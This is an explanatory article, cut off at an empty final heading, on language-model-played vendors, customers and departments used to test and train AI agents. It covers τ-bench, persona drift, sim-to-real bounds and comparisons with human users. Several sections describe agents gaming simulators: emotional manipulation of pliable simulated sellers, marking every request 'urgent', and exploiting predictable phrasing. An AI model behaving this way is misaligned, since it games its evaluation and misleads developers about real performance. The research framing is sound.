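# Simulated vendors, customers and departments played by language models: how faithful they are, how they drift, and what agents trained on them learn

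## What a simulated counterparty is and how one is built

A simulated counterparty is a program that plays the other side of an AI agent's dealings: the vendor the agent buys from, the customer it serves, or the department whose approval it needs. Most are large language models with written instructions to play a role. The agent is usually a language model too, but it also has tools to search a catalogue, place an order or change a record. Developers have the two converse to test agents before release and to train them.

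Companies already use agents of this kind to negotiate real purchases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of how language models bargain in supply chains, reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that systems from other companies handle procurement negotiations for Boeing and BP. In production, such agents work alongside approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off, so a purchase involves the buyer's own departments as well as the seller.

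Suppose a company asks an agent to buy 200 office chairs. The vendor lists the chair at $120 but will accept as little as $90, and the company will pay at most $110. The $90 and $110 are reservation prices, the worst price each party will accept, and neither side knows the other's. The finance department must approve any order above $15,000, and it requires a budget code and a second quote. The agent therefore has to negotiate with an outside vendor and then get approval from a department inside the company, so developers who want to simulate the whole task have to build both.

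Practising with real wholesalers would be slow, and they would soon stop answering. A half-trained agent might also reveal the most its company would pay, or agree to terms the company cannot honour. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons for simulating the users of chat assistants: simulated conversations are cheap, easy to multiply, and keep undertrained models away from people. When *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-4.1 on both sides of customer-service conversations, the agent cost about 9 cents a task and the simulated customer about 6. Simulation also takes less calendar time. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put each of 18 models through five simulated years of running an online shop and haggling with suppliers.

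Simulated users are older than large language models, with statistical versions dating from the 1990s. The best-known rule-based design is the agenda-based simulator that Schatzmann and colleagues published in 2007. It kept the user's goals on a stack and worked through them by hand-written rules. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a newer simulator of Chinese-speaking users, describes the older design as controllable but laborious to build and hard to extend to new subjects.

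### From persona to score

The persona describes the identity, aims, knowledge and manner that the simulated counterparty must keep to. It is usually a prompt, which can be short. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) includes one in full. It tells the model that it is simulating a human in a chat with an AI assistant, then supplies the person's goal, demographics, linguistic style and the conversation so far. The model must write only the next message, and must answer with a fixed keyword once its goal is met. Other personas read like character sketches. For phone support, Barres and colleagues wrote a patient 41-year-old office administrator who confirms each step and, as a harder case, a 64-year-old retired librarian who keeps phone use simple. A persona for the chair vendor would have to describe a firm as well as a person, including what the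 wholesaler stocks, how it sets payment terms, whether the sales representative has a quarterly target, and how curtly the representative writes.

Some of what the counterparty knows must be hidden so that the agent has something to find out. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of bargaining over a single price, gives each counterparty a private reservation price, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fan and colleagues base each supplier's hidden floor, the lowest price it will accept, on data on a real e-commerce platform. One of their suppliers, Ridge Express, quotes ¥149.81 for an item with a market price of ¥199.75, and its floor is ¥101.27. The hidden part is mostly the goal for a simulated customer, and the rulebook for a simulated finance department.

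A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding program has to include the history in each new prompt. Within one negotiation, that history is the messages so far. For a year of repeat orders, Fan and colleagues insert a record of earlier deals into each supplier's prompt. The record seems to matter less than one might expect, because in their design the prompt governs only how the supplier talks. The code that sets prices starts each negotiation afresh with the same hidden price floor.

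Something must also decide whether to accept, counter or walk away. A language model can do it, reading the persona and the latest offer and replying as it sees fit. Zhang and colleagues use code instead. Their simulated seller never accepts an offer below its reservation price. Above that price, the chance of acceptance rises with the size of the margin, with the seller's urgency and with the approach of the deadline. The seller can walk away only after a set number of rounds, and only while the offer on the table is below its limit. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer, which leaving aside a little random noise comes to:

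new price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation price)

Here λ is the share of the remaining distance that the seller gives up. It grows with urgency and shrinks with an aggressive stance. With λ at 0.2, the chair vendor would go from $120 to $114 and then to $109.20. The code also prevents the seller from raising its price or dropping below $90. In Fan and colleagues' adaptation of this design, a buyer who concedes quickly faces a firmer supplier, as tends to happen when people bargain.

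Approvals can be handled the same way. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated organisation whose approval centre has finance, legal and procurement specialists. They extracted 290 rules from the public handbook of the software company GitLab and from European data-protection law. Each rule pairs conditions with a decision, such as approve, reject or ask for more documents, and code works out the correct decision for any request. The specialists are the agents being tested, and the code marks their decisions. A developer who wanted a simulated finance department for the chair-buying agent could instead use the same kind of code as the approver. It could, for example, send back any order above $15,000 that has no second quote attached.

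Once the code has made a decision, a language model can put it into words. Zhang and colleagues pass the decision to GPT-5.2 with a cue for tone, and nothing GPT-5.2 writes can change a price or an outcome. Fan and colleagues' program also rejects any acceptance that doesn't match the coded quote, so if the language model misstates a price and the agent accepts it, the sale does not go through. A separate piece of code extracts the agent's offers, acceptances and refusals from its free-form messages.

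The last part is the check that scores the agent. For bargaining, a natural score is how much of the gap between the two reservation prices the agent captures. If the chairs go for $98, the company has saved $12 of a possible $20, a score of 0.6. Fan and colleagues' main score is what an agent owns at the end of the year, so buying goods that nobody then buys from the agent lowers the score even if the agent bargained well for them. When there is no such number, developers often ask a language model to grade the conversation, and sometimes the grader is the simulated counterparty itself. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats producing the user's messages and judging the agent as separate jobs, since a simulator might resemble people in one and not in the other.

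### Prompted, fine-tuned and rule-governed counterparties

A prompted simulator is a general-purpose language model instructed to play a role, with no further training for it. This is the most common kind because it needs no records of real people and a developer can write one in an afternoon. The suppliers in Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, are prompted simulators.

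A fine-tuned simulator starts from the same sort of model, but its makers train it further on what real people wrote in the role. Suh and colleagues trained one on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots, to write the next thing a user would type. The method requires transcripts. Chat users have left millions of them, but negotiations between sales representatives and corporate buyers are mostly in private inboxes, which probably helps explain why the best-developed simulated vendors rely on rules.

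A rule-governed counterparty makes its decisions with fixed code and uses a language model only for the wording. Fan and colleagues argue that if a language model makes a supplier's decisions, prices vary at random from run to run, so a good result may be luck. They add that the supplier stays "persuadable": an eloquent agent can talk it into selling below its own minimum price, and the test then measures how well the agent manipulates language models. Fixed code removes both problems. It also allows exact repetition, and Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models on the same 1,800 negotiation set-ups. But a coded supplier can do only what its designers thought of, whereas a real wholesaler short of $98 chairs might offer last year's model, throw in delivery or ask for a two-year contract. A bargaining rule can also be perfectly consistent without resembling how any actual wholesaler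 behaves.

A middle course is to let a language model make the choices but have the environment limit what it can choose. Barres and colleagues gave their simulated phone customers a mock handset with functions such as switching airplane mode on and off. The customer reports what the handset shows, so it has less room to invent. Human annotators then checked the conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer, such as breaking its instructions or saying something unnatural. They found at least one in 16% of the phone-support conversations, compared with 40% in a retail setting and 47% in an airline setting, where the customer had only written instructions. Mistakes serious enough to make the task impossible occurred in 6% of the phone-support conversations, compared with 12% in retail and 13% in airline. The three settings differ in more than the handset, and the phone figure comes from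 only 50 conversations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Testing, training and the agent's environment

In testing, the agent deals with the simulated counterparty and a check scores the result, but the agent doesn't change. Training does change the agent, and one way to do it is to generate many simulated conversations and have the model imitate the good ones. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) lists this use alongside evaluation and learning by trial and error.

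Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The agent attempts the task and receives a score, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. If holding at $95 for two more rounds tends to end in cheaper chairs and an approved order, the agent will learn to hold at $95. It doesn't need to be told why this works, and the reason may not apply to a human seller.

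Suh and colleagues' procedure is typical. The simulated user receives a goal, such as having a text rewritten more concisely, and talks with the assistant for up to five exchanges. The assistant never sees the goal and has to infer it from what the user writes. Two other language models, which can see the goal, each grade the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average is the assistant's reward.

In reinforcement learning, the counterparty is part of the environment, meaning everything that responds to the agent's actions and determines what the agent faces next. If the agent offers $95, the vendor may reply with a counter-offer, a question about delivery dates or a refusal, and the agent gets practice only in the situations that such replies lead to. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated environments made of text, puts a user's reply in the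 same category as a web page that loads after a click, because each is the next state of the world, given the current one and an action. Suh and colleagues observe that language models playing users tend to be predictable, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, so an agent that trains only with simulated users may never meet much of what real people will do.

### τ-bench

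Much of the research on simulated customers uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests that the AI company Sierra launched in June 2024. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, one language model receives a customer's instructions and plays the customer, while the agent under test receives the company's policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. For example, one airline customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles or, if that isn't possible, to cancel and rebook. The customer has a basic economy ticket, and the policy does not let the agent change it, or cancel it more than 24 hours after booking. The two models exchange messages until the customer is done. Code then compares the final database with the one correct handling would have produced, checks that the agent passed on any information the task required, and marks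 the run as a pass or a fail. Because a single success may be luck, results often include a measure called pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate runs.

τ-bench's design suits research on fidelity, which is how closely a simulated counterparty behaves like the real people or organisations it stands for. A researcher can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep the agent, tools and scoring the same, as Zhou and colleagues did with 451 participants. But a τ-bench customer has a request to make and no reservation price, so the benchmark is a better guide to simulated customers than to simulated vendors.

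τ²-bench, a later version from 2025, added the phone-support tasks with the mock handset. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, from March 2026, added banking tasks and live voice calls. It also corrected errors in the older tasks, so retail or airline scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

### Low fidelity, persona drift and staleness

If the simulated chair vendor gives way too easily, it may have done so from its first message, because training made the underlying model obliging and the persona did little to change that. This is low fidelity from the start. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of it in simulated customers, who are too cooperative and too alike and make the agent's job easier than real customers do. Comparing the vendor's opening messages with those of real sales representatives would reveal the problem.

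Persona drift occurs when a simulated counterparty moves away from its persona as an interaction goes on. A vendor may begin as a convincingly curt wholesaler and by the thirtieth message be offering to help the agent find savings. *Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study of simulated customer-service users, notes that the persona is commonly given only once, at the start, and that models left to sustain it unaided over many turns tend to slide back towards the voice of a helpful assistant. Detecting drift requires comparing early and late messages from the same run, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) says that studies usually treat a model's output as a single trial and leave open whether its behaviour holds up over a long exchange.

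A simulated vendor can also be faithful when it is built and wrong a year later, because the real wholesaler has raised its prices, changed owners or stopped offering credit. Staleness is the loss of fidelity that occurs when the real organisation changes and the simulation does not. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) analyses the general problem, in which an operator fits a simulator to historical data, finds the course of action that does best in it, and applies that to a real system that has since changed. Confusingly, the paper calls the change in the real system "drift". Fine-tuned simulators can also become outdated. Suh and colleagues' main simulator is based on WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, so it reproduces how people wrote to chatbots that newer ones have long since surpassed.

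The faults have different remedies, so it matters which one a simulation has. Repeating the persona every few turns may keep a drifting vendor in character, but it won't update a price list from last spring. Protecting against one fault also doesn't protect against the others. A rule-governed vendor with a coded floor of $90 will enforce it as consistently in the hundredth round as in the first, but will keep the same floor after the real wholesaler's costs have risen to $100.

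## Theory: why an agent can score well by learning the simulator

An agent's policy, π, is how it chooses its next message or action based on everything that has happened so far. J_sim(π) is the average score the policy gets with the simulated counterparty, and J_real(π) is the average it would get with the real one. Training uses only J_sim, so it raises that score, but a company that deploys the agent cares about J_real. The difference between the two averages is the sim-to-real gap.

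The measured gap between J_sim and J_real can be large. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran the same GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with real and simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people (J_real ≈ 0.64) and in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the customer (J_sim ≈ 0.83).

### How far apart the two scores can be

Suppose the score lies between 0 and 1 and a conversation lasts H turns. We can compare two counterparties by giving both the same conversation so far and comparing the probabilities of their possible replies. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference, over all sets of replies, in their probabilities of giving a reply from that set. If the simulated chair vendor accepts a $98 offer with probability 0.30, the real one accepts it with probability 0.25, and both otherwise send the same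 refusal, the distance is 0.05.

If the distance is at most ε at every point in every conversation, then for any policy

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ Hε

To see why, imagine running both negotiations side by side, with the same agent making the same random choices in each. We can also pair the two vendors' random choices so that, given the same conversation so far, their next replies match with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the replies match, the agent responds identically in both runs. The chance that the runs first diverge at any given turn is therefore at most ε, and the chance that they diverge at all is at most Hε. Their scores are equal if they never diverge and differ by at most 1 if they do.

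With ε = 0.05 and ten turns, the gap can be as large as 0.5. An agent that scores 0.8 in simulation might score 0.3 with real vendors, even if 19 of every 20 simulated replies are exactly what the real vendor would have written. By the same arithmetic, a difference of about 2% per reply could account for the gap that Phan and colleagues measured, if their conversations lasted ten turns.

Hε slightly overstates the possible gap, because two runs can diverge only once. The chance that they stay together for ten turns is at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the gap is at most about 0.40. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the argument behind this tighter bound, which tracks how much two probability distributions still overlap after each step. The gap can be this large. Suppose the simulated vendor never walks away, the real one leaves for good with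 probability 5% each turn, and the agent closes the deal only after the tenth turn. The agent then scores 1 in simulation and about 0.60 in reality.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, is the classic result of this kind. In its usual form, the agent can earn up to a point on every turn, so an early mistake can lower the score on every later turn. Lobel and Parr's account of that case, restated in total variation, gives a limit of εH(H − 1)/2, which is 2.25 points out of a possible 10 for the same ε and H. This form suits a year of repeat orders better than a single purchase, since the buyer may lose every later discount after one quarrel in January.

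Training adds a further loss by changing which policy the company uses. Lobel and Parr show that the policy with the highest J_sim can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the gap, because J_sim may be too low for the best real policy and too high for the one that training picks. If each error is 0.40, the shortfall could reach 0.80, so the bound guarantees very little.

### Why accuracy on logged conversations is not enough

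The bound requires the simulator to be accurate only on the histories that the trained agent reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the simulation lemma this way, with the error averaged over the situations the policy visits in the simulator rather than over old records. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) proves a version for policies that depend on the whole history, as a negotiating agent's policy must, and it doesn't average over old records either.

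But a developer usually checks a simulated vendor against records of past negotiations with buyers other than the agent. Suppose one in a thousand of those negotiations contains an emotional appeal, such as a plea that the buyer's small firm is struggling. A simulator could reproduce the other 999 perfectly, get the appeal completely wrong, and have an average error of 0.001. If an agent learns to plead in every negotiation, the simulator will respond wrongly in all of them.

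Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, express this with a coverage constant κ, the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. Their limit on the gap is κ times the simulator's average error on the data. Here κ is about 1,000 and the average error is 0.001, so the limit is about 1, which rules nothing out. If the logs contain no appeals, κ is infinite.

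A simulator that reproduces its logs exactly can still give a wrong estimate of how well a new agent will perform. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, give an example with a shop assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time and the poor one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half the logged conversations ended in a purchase. Suppose a developer labels each conversation with its outcome, trains a simulated customer to act out the label, and draws labels in the logged proportions. A new assistant that always recommends the good item should make a sale 80% of the time, but the simulation still shows 50% because half the labels are still purchases.

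In this case the error hides an improvement, but it would make a new assistant that always recommended the poor item look better than it is. A vendor's persona can have the same fault if its writer infers it from finished negotiations, because a trait such as "ends up giving 10% off" partly reflects the skill of the buyer in those negotiations. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend conditioning the simulator on traits fixed before the conversation starts, or on a state that it updates from the conversation so far. For a vendor, a sales target due this month would be a suitable trait.

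### Why training finds the errors

For any policy, J_sim is J_real plus the simulator's error. A search for the highest J_sim therefore favours both good policies and policies the simulator overrates. Suppose 20 tactics each save 8% with real vendors, and the simulator's estimates vary randomly around 8% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The tactic with the highest estimate will appear to save about 17% on average, or about 22% if there are 200 tactics. The real saving is 8% in both cases, so searching more tactics only widens the gap between the estimated and real saving.

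That example assumes the errors are random and small. The result can be worse with reinforcement learning, which can steer the agent towards large errors. Dann and colleagues describe a modified task in which an agent earns points for reaching situations that the simulator predicts badly. They prove that, under a smoothness condition, no policy can open a gap larger than the best score in that task, up to a constant. Ordinary training methods can therefore find a simulator's weak points. Dann and colleagues propose doing this on purpose to decide where to collect more real data.

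In an invented example, a buying agent has two tactics for a $10,000 order. Presenting competing quotes saves $800 with any vendor, while emotional appeals save $2,500 with a pliable simulated vendor and $100 with a real one. Training in simulation shifts the agent from quotes to appeals. The developer sees the agent's score roughly triple, but its savings with real vendors fall from $800 to $100. This is simulator overfitting, which means learning behaviour that scores well only because of peculiarities of the simulated counterparty.

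The obvious remedy is to add training vendors that resist appeals as real ones do. If they make up a share q of the total, appeals save on average

25(1 − q) + 1q = 25 − 24q

percent. This still beats 8 until q exceeds 17/24, or about 71%. A developer could make half the vendors perfectly realistic and get an agent that pleads with all of them.

All of that assumes the agent can't tell which sort of vendor it faces. If it can, the best policy is to plead with the pliable ones and show quotes to the rest, which saves an average of 25 − 17q percent. That beats using either tactic alone at any mixture, so the agent can learn to use quotes with realistic vendors even if only a small share are realistic, provided it gets enough practice.

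| Share of training vendors that resist | Always quotes | Always appeals | Chooses by vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 8% | 13% | 16.5% |
| 80% | 8% | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Real vendors | 8% | 1% | 1% to 8% |

The range in the last cell depends on how the agent tells vendors apart. If it makes one appeal, sees that the price hasn't moved and switches to quotes, it should get nearly 8% with real vendors. But it may have learned a cue that happens to separate the two groups in training, such as the pliable vendors' politeness. Real sales representatives are often polite, and the agent loses 7 points with each one it mistakes for pliable. Its training score is the same in both cases, so the score isn't evidence of which cue it learned.

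### Three routes to failure

The most direct way for an agent to score well is to exploit an error in the simulator, as the pleading agent does. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to that invented example. Before each message, a prompt tells the buyer's language model which of seven emotional states to adopt, including anger, sadness and happiness. An evolutionary search keeps and recombines the emotional patterns that win large savings in few rounds from sellers played by GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. In one set of runs, the buyers saved 11.4% of the asking price after one iteration of the search and 41.7% after five.

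Long and colleagues tested the evolved buyers on the same sellers and never on people, so nobody knows how much of the saving would remain with human sellers. Two results give reason to doubt that it would. Among buyers with one fixed emotion, anger and disgust worked on GPT-5-mini sellers, while sadness and fear worked on DeepSeek sellers, which looks more like a quirk of each model than a general fact about selling. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, found that with model-played sellers in their set-up, angry buyers reached a deal only 0.39% of the time, against 28.91% for happy ones.

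Other exploitable errors are unrelated to price. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users tend to agree with an agent's mistakes, so an agent can learn to win their approval without completing the task. If a simulated finance department approved any request marked "urgent", the agent would learn to mark every request urgent.

An agent can also fail when the simulator has no errors to exploit. If the simulator is as predictable as the ones Suh and colleagues describe, the agent's experience will be too narrow, even if each reply is one that a real vendor might send. Suppose real vendors do something unusual on 5% of turns, such as misreading the quantity or asking to split the delivery. About 40% of ten-turn negotiations will then include at least one such turn, and the agent will have had no practice handling them.

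*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The only difference was the simulator's temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. It was 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other. The agent with the more predictable customer earned higher training rewards. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 held steady. The other agent's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first agent's. *LOGIGEN* attributes the fall to the agent exploiting DeepSeek's predictable phrasing, but practising with too little variety would produce the same curves. The experiment also involved no people, so it doesn't show which agent would have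 served them better.

The last way an agent can score well is by using conventions it shares with the simulator. If both come from one model family, "that is about as far as I can go" might signal to both that another 3% is available. This can happen even if the simulated vendor is neither pliable nor dull. A human sales representative might take the sentence literally and end the call. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents that trained with copies of themselves had similar trouble with human partners, as a later section describes.

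The evidence for language models is indirect and mixed. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models struggle to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple games, largely because they reason poorly about what the partner believes. But in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write their game strategies as programs and refine them only through self-play. These agents achieved the best results yet with unfamiliar partners on two coordination benchmarks. Neither study compares partners from the agent's own model family with partners from another, and neither involves buying or selling.

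Developers can look for all three problems with cross-simulator evaluation, which tests an agent against simulated counterparties other than the one it trained with. A change of simulator should expose private conventions and the quirks of a single model. It won't expose a fault that every available simulator shares, so if all language models give way to pleading, an agent that pleads will pass every such test. Changing the simulator can also raise or lower scores by itself. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching the simulated customer from one version of Claude Sonnet to another changed a GPT-4o agent's success rate by nearly 9 points. A modest drop under a new simulator is therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

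### Varied training partners

Roboticists faced the same problem earlier, and their best-known answer is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulation so widely that reality looks like one more variation. Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a vision system on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it could then locate real objects. Peng and colleagues (2018) varied physical properties such as mass and friction while training a simulated robot arm to push an object. Their controller had a memory, so it could infer from the first few movements what sort of object it was pushing. A buying agent does much the same when it tries one appeal and then changes tactics.

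Some evidence supports the method for language models. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text and distractions to training environments helps agents perform in unfamiliar ones. Phan and colleagues trained their simulated user to show 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as shifting the goal step by step or declining to answer a clarifying question. Agents trained with it beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine simulators that were new to them. Their simulator was more realistic as well as more varied, so the gain can't be attributed to variety alone.

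Variation helps only if it covers how real partners behave. Suppose a share w of the training vendors act exactly like real ones, and the agent falls short of the best possible result by δ on average across all training vendors. The realistic vendors make up a share w of that average, so the agent's average shortfall with them can be at most δ/w. With an average shortfall of 1 point and 10% realistic vendors, the agent loses at most 10 points on average with real ones. With no realistic vendors, the training average sets no limit on the loss. A developer who gives the pliable vendor a hundred names, moods and product lines still has no realistic vendors if every version yields to appeals. Developers can sample friction from a plausible range, but nobody has a list of the ways wholesalers behave.

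Training with users who leave things out may not be enough either. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and on a set of booking tasks. To imitate such users, they deleted each sentence of the simulated user's replies with a probability of 0, 20% or 40%. With the least informative users, agents trained on a mixture of the three did no better, beyond run-to-run noise, than agents trained only with fully informative users. A prompt that made agents ask five times as often after a deletion changed little. Part of the trouble seems to be that standard training rewards every turn of a successful conversation equally. A 2-billion-parameter agent trained with the least informative users scored 76.8% with them on the booking tasks when the training method also compared individual turns, against 72.0% with the standard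 method.

### When a wrong simulator still teaches the right thing

The bound describes the worst case, and many simulator errors don't affect the agent's score. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the room badly but is perfect for training, because the static never affects the score. Similarly, a simulated vendor that never makes a typing error or mentions the weather would be easy to tell from a person, so ε would be close to 1. An agent could still learn to bargain from it if it changed its price for the same reasons as a real vendor. This is the best argument for rule-governed vendors, but it holds only if the rules correctly describe what changes a price.

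Errors that do affect the score are also harmless if the best action still scores highest. For example, a simulated vendor might give 12% off for competing quotes and 3% for appeals, when real vendors give 8% and 1%. J_sim then overstates the saving by 4 points, but the agent still learns to bring quotes and gets 8% from real vendors. Because quotes really beat appeals by 7 points, the agent will learn the better action as long as the simulator overrates appeals by less than 7 points more than it overrates quotes, whereas the pliable vendor overrated appeals by 24 points.

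This condition probably holds most often where the payoff depends on facts and rules. For example, attaching a second quote to an order above $15,000 works with any finance department that enforces the rule, even if the simulated one writes stiffly. The condition seems least likely to hold for persuasion, where the simulator determines the payoff. Bao and colleagues found one case where training with an unrealistic partner was useful. On the τ²-bench retail tasks, training a 4-billion-parameter agent only with fully informative users raised its success with the least informative ones from 32.0% to 41.2%. However, the same language model played both kinds of user, so they differed in how much they told the agent but not in how they responded to it.

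## Comparisons with people: how closely simulated customers match real ones

The theory doesn't predict how large the errors of actual simulators are. They are easiest to measure for simulated customers, because people can take the customer's place in τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to do this through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Participants read a customer's instructions, chatted with a GPT-5.2 agent and then filled in a survey about it. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The same agent then handled the same tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer.

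The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Phan and colleagues give the same figure, so the two results may come from the same conversations and shouldn't count as independent. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Developers had fine-tuned four other models to act like users or like people in general, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

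### The User-Sim Index

To find out where the simulated customers go wrong, Zhou and colleagues compared their messages with the participants' on four behavioural dimensions:

- Communication style has eight measures, including the length of messages, the share with three words or fewer, and the share containing a polite word or a dash.
- Information pattern is about how fast the customer hands over facts, such as the number of order numbers and email addresses per message.
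- Clarification covers expressions of doubt or certainty and the kinds of question the customer asks.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

Each measure gets a Dice score, which compares the simulator's figure with the human one:

Dice = 100 × 2 × (smaller figure) / (sum of the two figures)

If 15% of a simulated customer's messages contain a polite word and 5% of people's messages do, the score is 100 × 10/20 = 50. Equal rates would score 100. The score depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so 3% against 1% also gives 50, and for rare behaviour such as accusations, a few messages can change the score a lot. It also compares only averages, so a simulator whose customers are all mildly polite could score 100 against a population in which some people are effusive and others never say please.

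The fifth component is calibration error, which measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks with simulated customers and 70% with people, and on 30% of hard tasks with simulated customers and 40% with people. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the overall rates are 60% and 55%, only 5 points apart. The calibration error is 15 points, the average of the 20-point gap on easy tasks and the 10-point gap on hard ones. For the sixth component, the models fill in the same survey about the agent as the participants, and the score falls as their ratings move away from the participants'.

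The User-Sim Index is the average of the six measures, with calibration error subtracted from 100 so that higher is always better. Comparing the groups of human participants with one another gives 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling for simulators. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error (points) | Index |
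|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
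| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

Style and ratings account for about two-thirds of the distance between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. Some of that may be harmless, for the reasons given in the previous section. For example, in a comparison on 50 tasks, 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages contained a dash, against 1.7% of people's, but an agent probably handles an order the same way with or without dashes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, ranks 28th of 31 on the index, yet the agent's success rates with it match those with people as closely as the participant groups match one another. The index therefore summarizes fairly well how lifelike a simulated customer is, but it doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will score about the same with people.

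### What simulated customers do differently

People are much terser than simulated customers. In the transcripts, 29% of the participants' messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used a polite word in 49% of its messages, while people did so in 15.3%. Simulated customers also give information sooner. On the 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, while people put 32% of theirs.

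Two of Zhou and colleagues' examples show why this makes the agent's job easier. In one, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant gave just a name and postcode when asked, couldn't say which order it was, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order and refund method together, and finished in three turns. In the other, the agent pulled up the wrong flight reservation. The participant bluntly said so more than once. GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to the booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different route.

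GPT-4o changed its plan or offered an alternative in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers quietly work around an agent's errors, whereas people object. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other differences, because the program counted certain words and phrases in all the customer's messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

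Zhou and colleagues tried to correct these faults through the persona, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of doubt rose to twice the human rate, the share of messages with a dash rose to 73%, calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist.

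Language models also rate agents more generously than people do. When asked whether the agent seemed human-like, on a scale of no, partially or yes, GPT-5.1 gave ratings that were higher than the participants' by more than half the length of the scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for task success. The participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check too, and thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. Some of them were surely wrong, since a customer can't see whether the agent has changed the wrong record, but their satisfaction and the automatic score clearly measure different things.

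### Differences between groups of speakers

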